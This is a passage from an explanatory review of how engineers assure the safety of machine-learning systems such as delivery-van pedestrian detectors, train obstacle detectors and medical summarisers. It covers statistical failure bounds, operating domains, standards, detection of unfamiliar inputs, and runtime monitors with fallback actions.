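The ratio bound from the section on certificates gives a similar result. Night driving becomes 50 times as common, so B is 50 and the bound is 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005. Both calculations assume that the vans' night driving is like the night driving in the trials. If all 300 night trials were on lit streets, neither bound applies to unlit roads.

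The company would have done better to split the 30,000 trials evenly between day and night. The pooled bound of 0.0001 would then hold for its vans, and the separate bounds for day and night would both be about 0.00025, which would also bound the failure probability for any mix of the two.

Bounding the failure probability separately in each scenario takes more trials as the number of scenarios grows. With 100 scenarios, the bound for each is about 7.6/n after n trials without failure, if all the bounds are to hold together. To bound the failure probability at 0.0001 in every scenario, engineers need 76,000 trials without failure in each, or 7.6 million in total. Real scenarios can also be very narrow. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a junction with traffic lights, in a city,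 on a dry day, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with one version of the software.

### Weighting scenarios by how often they occur

If scenario i makes up a share wᵢ of a system's use and the system fails in it with probability pᵢ, the overall failure probability is

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ.

Software engineers call the list of shares the operational profile. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) point out that a classifier's expected error under this profile is the same quantity as the "probability of failure on demand" in IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems. Safety engineers can therefore use a machine-learning error rate directly in a conventional safety argument, as long as the shares match the system's real use. The paper also identifies changes to the profile as a major challenge for any argument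 based on past operation.

If a test included scenarios in the wrong proportions, engineers can correct its score by reweighting the results. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and reweighting to that ratio lowers the accuracy to 90.7%. Reweighting corrects the average but adds no evidence, so it can't make up for having only 300 night trials.

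For a railway line, each scenario's share is much harder to specify, because weather, curves, signals and road crossings combine in many ways. With Wiesbrock's method, engineers specify only how common each condition is on its own and how conditions influence one another, and software calculates the probability of each combination. Test cases drawn using these probabilities occur in realistic proportions. A common alternative, combinatorial testing, covers the combinations about equally often, so its pass rate doesn't estimate the failure rate in use.

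Ideally, engineers would group scenarios so that every case in a group was equally likely to fail. Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly possible in practice, but argues that any approximation of the real mix is better than none. That is reasonable for estimating an average, but the estimate can be badly wrong if engineers guess that a rare and dangerous scenario makes up one in a million cases when it really makes up one in a thousand.

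A weighted estimate can also show where further tests would help most. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) estimates the failure probability in a scenario as 1/(t + 2) after t tests, multiplies it by the scenario's share, and recalculates the total when the shares change. For the braking system, the estimate is about 0.00007 with 1% night driving and 0.0017 with an even mix. Another 1,000 night tests without failure would lower the even-mix estimate to 0.0004, while another 1,000 day tests would hardly change it.

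### Starting from partial beliefs

The formula 1/(t + 2) gives the average failure probability for someone who initially considered every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Zhao and colleagues warn that this starting point adds unjustified assumptions, and that the result can be dangerously optimistic when failures are rare. They recommend conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only a partial belief and the method finds the most pessimistic complete set of beliefs consistent with it.

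For example, suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε, and wants to know whether it is at most a larger limit b. In the least favourable case, the failure probability is either exactly ε or just above b. After n trials without failure, the confidence that it is at most b is therefore at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

With ε = 0.00001, b = 0.0001 and 30,000 trials, an assessor who starts with 50% confidence ends with at least 94%, but one who starts with 10% ends with only 62%. The starting confidence therefore needs its own evidence, such as proofs about the network or records of how engineers trained it.

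Cautious assumptions can still produce an optimistic answer if they were chosen for a different question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, finds that the least favourable beliefs for one question, such as the expected failure rate, are not the least favourable for another, such as the confidence in a limit on that rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to trials that may not be independent.

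Salako and Muhammad show that missing detail in the data can have the same effect. Their example is a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by intervening unnecessarily. If the log records the number of failures but not their type, even a deliberately cautious assessment can overstate the monitor's reliability. The type can be hard to establish, because a safe outcome after the monitor brakes doesn't show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, often in a simulator.

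### Obstacle detectors for driverless trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) studies uncrewed freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h. It uses a limit of 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour. It assumes that a single-camera detector misses 4% of obstacles, and that a train meets an obstacle or degraded images twice a day. One such detector would then miss about 0.003 obstacles per hour, or about 33,000 times the limit.

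Their design uses six detectors, arranged in three pairs. In each pair, one detector uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, or a network with different training. The train brakes if any of the six reports an obstacle, so it fails to brake only if all six miss. If they miss independently of one another, the rate is

(2/24) × 0.04⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

which is about 300 times better than the limit.

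The result depends almost entirely on the detectors missing obstacles independently of one another. Suppose that one obstacle in a thousand is of a kind that all six detectors miss, such as a grey object on grey ballast at dusk. Each detector's own miss rate rises only from 4% to 4.1%, an increase that a test could easily fail to detect. But the whole system misses at least 8 × 10⁻⁵ obstacles per hour, over 800 times the limit. The system would meet the limit only if such obstacles were rarer than about one in 830,000.

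Gleirscher and colleagues propose testing whether two detectors are independent by finding which pixels mattered to each and checking statistically whether the two sets are related. This may not measure the right thing, since two good detectors should both use the pixels that show the obstacle. Two detectors can also fail independently on ordinary images and still fail together in a rare condition. Zhao and colleagues regard the dependence between channels as an open problem because both are likely to fail on a hard case. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that the European railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults.

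Even confirming the 4% takes a large test. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues calculate in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) that engineers need 367,702 independent images to be 99.9% confident that the true error rate is at most 0.1 percentage points above an estimate of 4%. They call the independence of these images the crucial problem. A person may choose pictures of a cow, a car and a fallen tree as three different obstacles, but the network may process them in nearly the same way.

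Their alternative groups images into classes by how the trained network processes them. Two images belong to the same class if gradual changes can turn one into the other without altering the network's answer. Engineers then estimate how often images fall into each class in which the network misses obstacles. To be safe, they add the probability that an image falls into a class they have not yet found, counting every such image as a missed obstacle.

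Peleska and colleagues illustrate the method with invented figures because no public collection of real railway obstacles existed. In their example, 450,000 images give an estimated miss rate of 2.0% and an upper limit of about 2.1%. The method needs about as many images as the simple test but gives better evidence that the test has covered the network's different ways of processing an image. The class frequencies still come from the test images, so a railway line with different obstacles needs new estimates.

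### Updating the estimate while the system runs

Engineers can also estimate the mix during use. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, do this with a tree of events, a tool from nuclear and aerospace safety. The tree first splits inputs into familiar and shifted ones, and then splits each group into correct and wrong answers. If s is the share of shifted inputs, the estimated accuracy is

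(1 − s) × (accuracy on familiar inputs) + s × (accuracy on shifted inputs).

The share of shifted inputs, s, can be estimated with a detector for unfamiliar inputs, after correcting for the detector's mistakes. Suppose it flags 90% of shifted inputs and 10% of familiar ones. If it flags 26% of recent inputs, the estimate of s is (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 20%. In one of the study's datasets, made up of wildlife camera pictures, the network was right on 87% of familiar validation images and 31% of shifted ones. If 20% of images were shifted, its estimated accuracy would be about 76%.

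Across five datasets, the estimates were typically off by 0.01 to 0.1. When shifts were common, this error was often at least ten times smaller than the error from assuming that the validation score still held. The method usually gave no improvement when shifts were rare.

Estimates with errors of this size can show that a network has become much worse, but they are far too imprecise to show that it is safe. An estimate that may be off by 0.01 can't distinguish a failure probability of 0.0001 from one a hundred times higher.

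The method also needs labelled examples of the shift the system will meet. Accuracy at finding polyps in bowel images was 71%, 74% and 33% on three shifted collections. If engineers assume 74% and half of the inputs resemble the last collection, their estimate is about 20 percentage points too high.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also attach a cost to each outcome, using American treatment costs as an example. Without a detector for unfamiliar images, using the network became more expensive than having a clinician handle every case once about 40% of inputs were shifted. When images flagged by a detector went to a clinician, that threshold rose to about 90%. But without the detector, the method substantially underestimated the cost when shifts were frequent, and underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating.

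### The operating domain in human terms

All these methods need a list of scenarios, which usually comes from the operating domain. The engineering association SAE defines this domain as the conditions for which engineers design a driving system, including weather, geography, time of day and road features. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, argue that such a description can only be coarse. Engineers can list junctions and traffic lights but not every texture and reflection, so they have to capture those details by recording on many real roads. The list can also become outdated, as it did when electric scooters appeared.

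In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) make the more basic objection that the conditions a neural network handles well need not match any category that people use. Engineers can build a pump for a range of temperatures and check with a thermometer that it stays within that range, but a neural network receives arrays of numbers. Fog that is hard for a driver may be easy for the network, and the network can mistake a mural on a building for a bus when a driver would easily recognise it. Ryan and McDermid expect that relying too much on a human description of the operating conditions will lead to false confidence.

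Suppose a detector never misses pedestrians in ordinary clothes at night, but misses 10% of those in reflective clothing (invented figures). At a site where 2% of pedestrians wear reflective clothing, the failure rate at night is 0.2%. Beside roadworks where 60% wear it, the rate is 6%. Engineers who test at the first site and list the scenario only as "night" would apply the 0.2% rate to the roadworks too. More night trials at the first site would make them more confident in that rate without revealing the higher one.

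Ryan and McDermid propose examining the trained network to find out which conditions it handles, and using the result for safety analysis and monitoring. They aren't sure this is feasible, and retraining could change the result. Peleska and colleagues' classes are a step in this direction, but engineers still need human categories. A company planning to enter a new city can look up how often it rains there, but has no such statistics for classes that exist only inside its network.

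### From a concern to a hazard

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. It starts with a general claim, such as "the van brakes for pedestrians", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Abrecht and colleagues organise the part about neural networks around a chain that follows ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles. A safety concern is the source of a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in the network. A triggering condition activates the weakness and produces a wrong output, which may make the vehicle behave hazardously.

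The table applies this chain to the pedestrian detector in the delivery vans.

| Step | Example | Evidence that could address it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concern | The training data contain few night frames | Counts of training frames in each scenario |
| Functional insufficiency | The network relies on cues that are weak or misleading in the dark | Stress tests and matched pairs |
| Triggering condition | A person in reflective clothing crosses an unlit road | Data on how often this happens where the vans drive |
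| Wrong output | "No pedestrian" | Trials under this condition, with an upper bound on the failure rate |
| Hazardous behaviour | The van doesn't brake | Track tests of the whole van, including its other sensors |

The same wrong output can have different causes that need different remedies. Training on more night frames may help with darkness but do nothing about an attacker's sticker on a sign. A wrong output may also be harmless, as when a network mistakes an unfamiliar sign for another that also requires the car to stop.

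The vans' safety case would need night trials to support its claim about night driving, because the pooled bound of 0.0001 doesn't apply. If there are too few night trials, the company can restrict the vans to daytime and collect more evidence. Zhao and colleagues say operators normally start with restrictions and relax them as confidence grows.

### What standards and regulators ask

According to Salako and Muhammad, ISO 26262, the basic safety standard for road vehicles, deals with malfunctions. A network that works as designed but makes an error on an unusual road falls under ISO 21448 instead. Abrecht and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 requires makers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. It also requires them to monitor vehicles in use to check earlier estimates and find new risks, such as the situations behind the Waymo recalls.

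ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI in vehicles and gives guidance on building a safety argument. Abrecht and colleagues described it as forthcoming in 2024, and by 2026 Salako and Muhammad listed it among the standards in use. The standard UL 4600 sets out how to examine the evidence in a safety case for an autonomous product. Gleirscher and colleagues use it because the European railway standards don't cover functions that depend on machine learning, but they note that it lacks the kind of numerical failure limits those standards use.

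IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, says that AI can't yet show compliance with conventional good practice and needs other safety arguments. The guidance also says it is critical to use a system only in the environments for which engineers have validated it.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, published its AI guidance as a concept paper in 2024. Ryan and McDermid count it among the documents converging on a rigorously defined operating domain, so their objection applies to it too.

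The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical AI get advance approval for specified changes, such as retraining on images from a new scanner. Its final, non-binding guidance, issued in December 2024, recommends that the maker's plan describe the changes, how the maker will test them, and their benefits and risks. The guidance concerns changes to the software, so a plan doesn't by itself protect a hospital whose patients change while the software stays the same.

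Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their environment. For AI in medical devices, these duties will begin in August 2027 at the earliest. Cars, trains and aircraft come under separate EU safety laws, and legislators or regulators must take the Act's requirements into account when they add rules on AI under those laws.

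The makers of high-risk systems must also state each system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 15 sets no minimum and doesn't specify the mix of conditions for measuring it. If such a rule applied to the pedestrian detector, its maker could truthfully state an accuracy of 96.6%, even though the delivery company would get 84%.

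## Detecting unfamiliar cases and handing over control

A safety-critical system doesn't have to act on every answer its network gives. Engineers can add a runtime monitor, a program that scores each case while the system is in use. If the score passes a threshold, the system uses the network's answer. Otherwise it abstains and takes a fallback action, such as stopping or calling a person.

Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and selective error is the probability that an answer it gives is wrong. A stricter threshold always lowers coverage, but it lowers selective error only if wrong answers tend to get worse scores than right ones.

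### What the scores measure

The simplest score is the network's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any answer. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a cat-and-dog classifier that is given a picture of an aeroplane. It can only answer "cat" or "dog", and may do so confidently if the aeroplane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. They tested 14 image networks with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures. With confidence and similar scores, these thresholds also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures on average.

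Confidence is even less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs when a network relies on a shortcut such as the background. If water birds mostly appear on water in the training data, the network can be very confident that a boat on water is a water bird. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) reports that detection got much worse as the correlation between background and label in the training data increased.

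Another score measures disagreement among several networks trained for the same task. Suppose two networks each give "pedestrian" a probability of 50%. Now suppose instead that one gives it 100% and the other 0%. The average is 50% both times, but only the second pair disagrees. Entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, separates the two situations:

disagreement = (entropy of the average prediction) − (average entropy of the predictions).

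The score is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the first pair and 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the second. But it misses errors from a shortcut that all the networks share, and it can become less effective with more training data. Li and colleagues estimated the uncertainty about the last layer of a network that sorted pictures into aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the uncertainty shrank and detection of unfamiliar pictures got worse. More pictures of trucks reduce uncertainty about how to recognise a truck, but they don't show what other objects might appear.

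Distance scores compare an input with the training data. The comparison usually takes place in the network's second-to-last layer, which turns an input x into a list of features e(x). A common choice, the Mahalanobis distance, is

min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average of the features for class c, and Σ describes how the features scatter around these averages. This score misses any difference that the network had no reason to learn. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats'. The AUC for telling dogs from familiar pictures was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

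Even when some features distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, most features may be irrelevant to that distinction. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but a selection that improved detection of one kind of unfamiliar image worsened detection of others. To choose the right combinations, engineers would have to know in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

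The scores also perform poorly on other kinds of data. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) tested whether scores could detect changed operating conditions in series of measurements. Confidence had an AUC of 0.528, and a distance score had an AUC of 0.666. At a threshold that caught 95% of the changed cases, the distance score would also have flagged 72% of the familiar ones. *CURE-OOD* (2026) reports that scores designed for classifiers fail on networks that predict patients' survival from scans, because the outputs of these networks don't measure confidence in a class.

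Engineers can also train a network to give low-confidence predictions on examples of unfamiliar inputs. In Li and colleagues' experiments, this improved the detection of most new kinds of object but lowered accuracy on familiar objects in changed conditions by more than 10%. That makes it a poor choice for a hospital that wants its network to work on images from a new scanner rather than reject them all.

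### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

A monitor on the delivery vans should warn when the pedestrian detector is wrong, not whenever the scene is unusual. Suppose a monitor recognises night frames perfectly. Out of 100 frames from the vans, it flags the 50 taken at night. It catches 15 of the detector's 16 errors, but also discards 35 correct answers. In the original test, where most errors happened by day, the same monitor would catch only 44% of them.

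Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) did this experiment with real networks in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They paired each of three image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images and tested two network designs on every pairing. The unfamiliar images either showed new classes of object or were familiar images altered by changes such as blur or by adversarial disturbances. Because they knew where each image came from, they could simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images.

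Even when the unfamiliar images showed new classes, which the network can't classify correctly, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. The missed errors were on familiar images. The detector missed more when the images were blurred or otherwise changed, and it also rejected many correct answers in those cases. The 7% depends on the mix of images in the test and would be higher if unfamiliar images were rarer.

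It is also unclear how different an input must be to count as unfamiliar. In one example, Guérin and colleagues made test images brighter in three steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. A monitor that rejects every brightened image discards about four correct answers at the first step for every error it catches.

A good detector of unfamiliar inputs may be a poor detector of errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and found that they ranked differently on the two tasks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that simple scores based on the predicted probabilities were best at catching errors, while the best detector of unfamiliar inputs depended on the network and the size of the shift. According to the literature review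 in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), more elaborate scores rarely beat plain confidence at catching errors, though no score was best in every setting on medical images under shift. Confidence is little help, however, when a shortcut makes the network confidently wrong.

It may be better to keep two scores, one for unfamiliarity and one for likely error. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports that classifiers were substantially more reliable with two scores than with one. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs helped noticeably when the inputs were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar.

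### When detection can be learned at all

Some of these failures have a mathematical cause. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner trained only on familiar cases. It calls detection learnable if the learner's error approaches the lowest that any available rule can reach as the number of training cases grows. This must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

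A monitor can't, in general, learn to detect unfamiliar cases if their distribution can overlap with that of familiar ones. For example, suppose familiar sensor readings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and unfamiliar ones from 0.5 to 1.5. If most readings in use are familiar, the monitor should accept those between 0.5 and 1, but if most are unfamiliar, it should reject them. The training data contain only familiar readings, so the monitor can't learn from them which is the case.

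Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap. For ordinary fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only a finite number of images, but that number is far too large for the result to be of practical use. They also give conditions under which detection can succeed, for instance when one rule is close to the best for both the familiar data and every unfamiliar distribution that might come with them. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection method to work everywhere.

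Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They let the amount of data needed depend on the distribution, and show that detection is then learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The monitor accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training example, so it never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows.

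This may take a great many examples. With ten sensor readings, each between 0 and 1, and a limit of τ = 0.1 on the difference in any reading, one example covers a box with sides of at most 0.2. If familiar readings can occur in any combination, covering them all takes at least 5¹⁰ (almost 10 million) examples. Engineers also have to know τ, and pixel distance is again a poor guide, since a picture of a person in dark clothing on an unlit road may differ very little from one of an empty road.

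### Guarantees for the answers that remain

A monitor can be useful without recognising anything as unfamiliar, provided that engineers can limit the error among the answers it lets through. This approach is called selective prediction. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, describe a test for it. Engineers first fix the network, the score and a list of thresholds from strict to lenient. They then collect fresh labelled cases for calibration. If the system answers n of them at some threshold and gets E wrong, the threshold passes when

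P(at most E errors in n answers, if the true error rate were α) ≤ δ.

Engineers start with a strict threshold, relax it step by step until one fails the test, and keep the last one that passed. The selective error is then at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. If the system makes no errors, the calculation is the same as for a test record without failures, and a threshold needs at least 29 answers to pass when α = 10% and δ = 5%.

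Engineers need more data when the true error is close to the limit. If the true error is 5%, they need 179 answered cases for an 80% chance of passing. To certify 50 groups at once, such as 50 kinds of request, they need 450 cases in each group if the true error is 5% and 13,407 if it is 9%. A single certificate for all the groups requires far fewer cases, but it can be granted even when most answers in one group are wrong.

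Conformal prediction takes another route. In its basic form, the system gives a set of answers, large enough to include the correct one in a chosen share of cases. A variant called conformal risk control limits other kinds of error. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, apply it to medical summaries written by language models. A second model scores how well the patient's record supports each sentence, and CARE flags sentences with low scores for a clinician to check. A document counts as a failure if any unsupported sentence escapes the flags. If k of n calibration documents are failures at some threshold, CARE chooses the threshold with the fewest flags for which

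(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 350 documents and α = 15%, k can be at most 51. The 1 is added in case the new document is also a failure. If that document comes from the same source as the others, it is no more likely to be a failure than any of them, so the probability of failure is at most α on average.

The guarantee depends on GPT-5's judgement of which sentences in the calibration data were unsupported. In 46 documents that clinicians checked, CARE flagged 88% of the sentences they considered unsupported.

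Both methods work with any network and any score; a poor score only makes the system abstain or raise flags more often. But both guarantees assume that the calibration cases come from the same distribution as the cases the system meets in use, so they don't cover the distribution shifts that engineers might want a monitor to detect.

### How the guarantees carry over

Priye and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails, using networks that sort users' requests by intent. Every answer such a network can give to an out-of-scope request is wrong. When these requests made up 30% of the traffic, precision (the share of answers that were right) fell to 75.3%, against a target of 90%.

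Because this is a label shift, the researchers could reweight the calibration cases. With the exact label proportions, precision recovered to 93.5%, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated proportions, it answered 68.7%, but precision was 86.7%, below the target.

They also turned some confident correct answers into errors, creating a concept shift, which reweighting by the inputs can't correct. After a 5% shift, recalibration with fresh labels brought precision back to 91.3%, with about half of the requests answered. After a 10% shift, no threshold passed, so the system answered nothing. Monitoring that collected labels for 5% of the traffic detected only 11.3% of the smaller, 2.5% shifts within 2,000 probes.

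The thresholds in CARE transferred better. Besides flagging unsupported sentences, CARE points out important sentences in the record that the summary seems to have left out. It was meant to miss at most 15% of these omissions on average. Bedi and colleagues applied the thresholds from each of five document collections to the other four. The miss rate stayed within the limit in 19 of the 20 transfers and was 15.5% in the other.

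No guarantee covered these transfers. They succeeded largely because the thresholds were cautious, missing only 2% to 10% of omissions on their own collections. Because of that caution, clinicians using CARE had to review 62% to 72% of the sentences in the record on three of the collections. The flags for unsupported sentences had a smaller safety margin. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated them on short documents and used them on long ones, the failure rate in one collection rose to 17.5%.

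A monitor can also get better at handling unfamiliar conditions even if it offers no guarantee. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) presents one for robot arms that learn by trial and error. A network called a safety critic estimates the risk that an action will lead to a violation, such as toppling a stack of blocks, and how uncertain that estimate is given its training data. The table shows results outside the training conditions, such as with changed camera images or unfamiliar objects nearby. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of unsafe runs and the share of safe runs that a critic identifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

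| Task | Balanced accuracy, risk estimate only | Several critics combined | SEVI | Unsafe runs SEVI caught | Safe runs SEVI accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a block from a stack (simulated) | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 73% | 88% |
| Fitting a nut on a peg (simulated) | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 48% | 83% |
| Plugging in a USB connector (real robot) | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 57% | 91% |

Without the uncertainty estimate, SEVI's critic scored only 0.66 on the block task, and the real robot averaged 32 unsafe events per three-hour training session instead of 15. So a sign of unfamiliarity can be useful alongside an estimate of risk, though it is a poor substitute for one. But SEVI still missed 43% of the unsafe runs when the real robot was outside its training conditions.

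### Stopping is also a decision

After an alarm, something else has to take over. If it is a person, false alarms are a problem because an operator who gets used to them may dismiss a real one. On the USB task, SEVI catches 57% of unsafe runs and accepts 91% of safe ones. If 1% of runs were unsafe, only about 6% of alarms from a monitor with these rates would be for unsafe runs.

Handing over only part of a task can help. When Bedi and colleagues made the system withhold whole summaries instead of flagging sentences, it withheld between 28% and 84% of them, including many that had no unsupported sentences. With flags, clinicians could keep the draft. In a small study with three clinicians and 75 reviews, the share of omissions that either the clinician or CARE pointed out rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and reviews took no longer. But the clinicians edited unsupported sentences about equally often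 with and without a flag, so flagging a mistake doesn't ensure that someone corrects it. A person can also give the wrong answer, as the remote worker did when a Waymo car sent a query about a school bus.

A car on a freeway may have no time to wait for a person. Stopping seems the cautious choice, but a car that stops in a fast lane or on a railway crossing creates a new danger. If p is the probability that the network is wrong, and the harm from acting on a right answer is negligible, stopping is better only if

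p × (harm from acting on a wrong answer) > (harm from stopping).

Suppose acting on a wrong answer has an expected harm of 100, and stopping has an expected harm of 1 on a quiet street and 20 on a freeway (invented figures). The car should stop on the street if the probability of a wrong answer is above 1%, but on the freeway only if it is above 20%. A single threshold for both roads would make the car stop too rarely on the street or too often on the freeway. The monitor also needs a reliable estimate of this probability, which is hardest to get in unfamiliar conditions.

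When the first controller's actions look dangerous or the critic has little evidence, a second controller moves Shithil and Liu's robot back to a safer position, and the first one then tries again. Simply stopping could leave the robot pressing a connector against the wrong part of a circuit board. For the USB task, people demonstrated the recovery in 200 runs that started close to failure, so that the robot would not have to risk damage to learn it. The recovery controller is itself a trained network, however, so engineers need to test it in the situations where it takes over, including ones that the demonstrations didn't cover.
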